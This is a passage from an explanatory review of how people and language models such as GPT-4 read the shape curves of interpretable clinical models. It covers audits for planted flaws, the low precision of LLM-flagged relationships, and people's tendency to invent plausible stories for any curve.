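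These results come from 2023 versions of the models, so they are weak evidence about the error rates of current ones. A few lines of code could also do all three tasks perfectly from the lookup tables. Asking a language model to point out anything surprising is a more interesting use. GPT-4 picked out the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, a blood measure that is usually high in sicker patients. The predicted risk falls above a level of about 5 and again above 10.4. GPT-4 suggested that there might be too few patients with such high levels, or that they might get more aggressive treatment. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful, but Bordt and colleagues did not test either explanation. The treatment explanation closely resembles the published account of the asthma rule, so GPT-4 may have taken it from there.

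To check that GPT-4 was using the curves and not just repeating what it had learned about the subject, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4's description changed to match, and GPT-4 called the new pattern counterintuitive. Bordt and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) gives better measurements for a related task. The language model had no curves to read and could only send inputs to a clinical model and look at its predictions. It found the planted flaws in 23 of 24 models (96%), and the three blinded runs on each model always agreed. A script written for the purpose also found nearly all the flaws.

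The language model did much worse at finding unexpected relationships in the data. Only about one in nine of those it reported held up in later patients. That is twice the rate for randomly chosen pairs, but lower than the rate for a shorter list of the strongest candidates from a regression scan. Anyone who uses a language model this way can expect to discard most of the relationships it flags.

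### Stories that fit the curves

The creatinine example also illustrates a common objection to reading curves at all, that people can explain almost any shape. If risk rises with creatinine, readers can say the patients' kidneys are failing, and if it falls, they can say the patients are getting better care. Since readers can explain either direction, a plausible explanation is not evidence that the curve is right.

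Kaur and colleagues' survey has several cases of this. One participant approved of a model that gave widowed people a higher chance of a high income, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another saw a chart with rearranged feature names and still came up with a story about education and marriage that made "actual sense". Rosenberger and colleagues quote an insight that attributes the morning and evening peaks in bicycle hire to commuters. The explanation is probably right, but when scoring insights they gave credit for using context whether or not anyone could check it.

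People easily turn stories like these into causal claims, and none of these studies measured how often that happens. Hegselmann and colleagues used statements about what is "associated with" risk, so a doctor could answer correctly while believing that the breathing rate itself was killing patients. A simple, direct test would be to show people a curve from simulated data, such as the breakfast example, and ask what would happen to the outcome if somebody changed the feature.

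Defenders of the plots point out that experts have found real faults by reading them, such as the asthma rule and the drop in the PF ratio. Hegselmann and colleagues also removed 157 implausible measurements from their data after looking at the curves. These examples show that reading the plots can work, but they can't give a success rate, because faults that go unnoticed aren't published. The 11 detections out of 44 are closer to a rate, though they come from a few people who worked briefly with data that most of them didn't know.

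The objection and the reply are compatible, because noticing an odd shape and explaining it are different tasks. A reader can notice one with only the curve and some idea of what to expect, but explaining it takes other evidence. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which fits explainable boosting machines to genetic sequences, also treats its curves as something to test against other evidence. If a curve is flat and then jumps, the model has learned a threshold, and a biologist can build a sequence that crosses it to test whether the real effect is abrupt or gradual.
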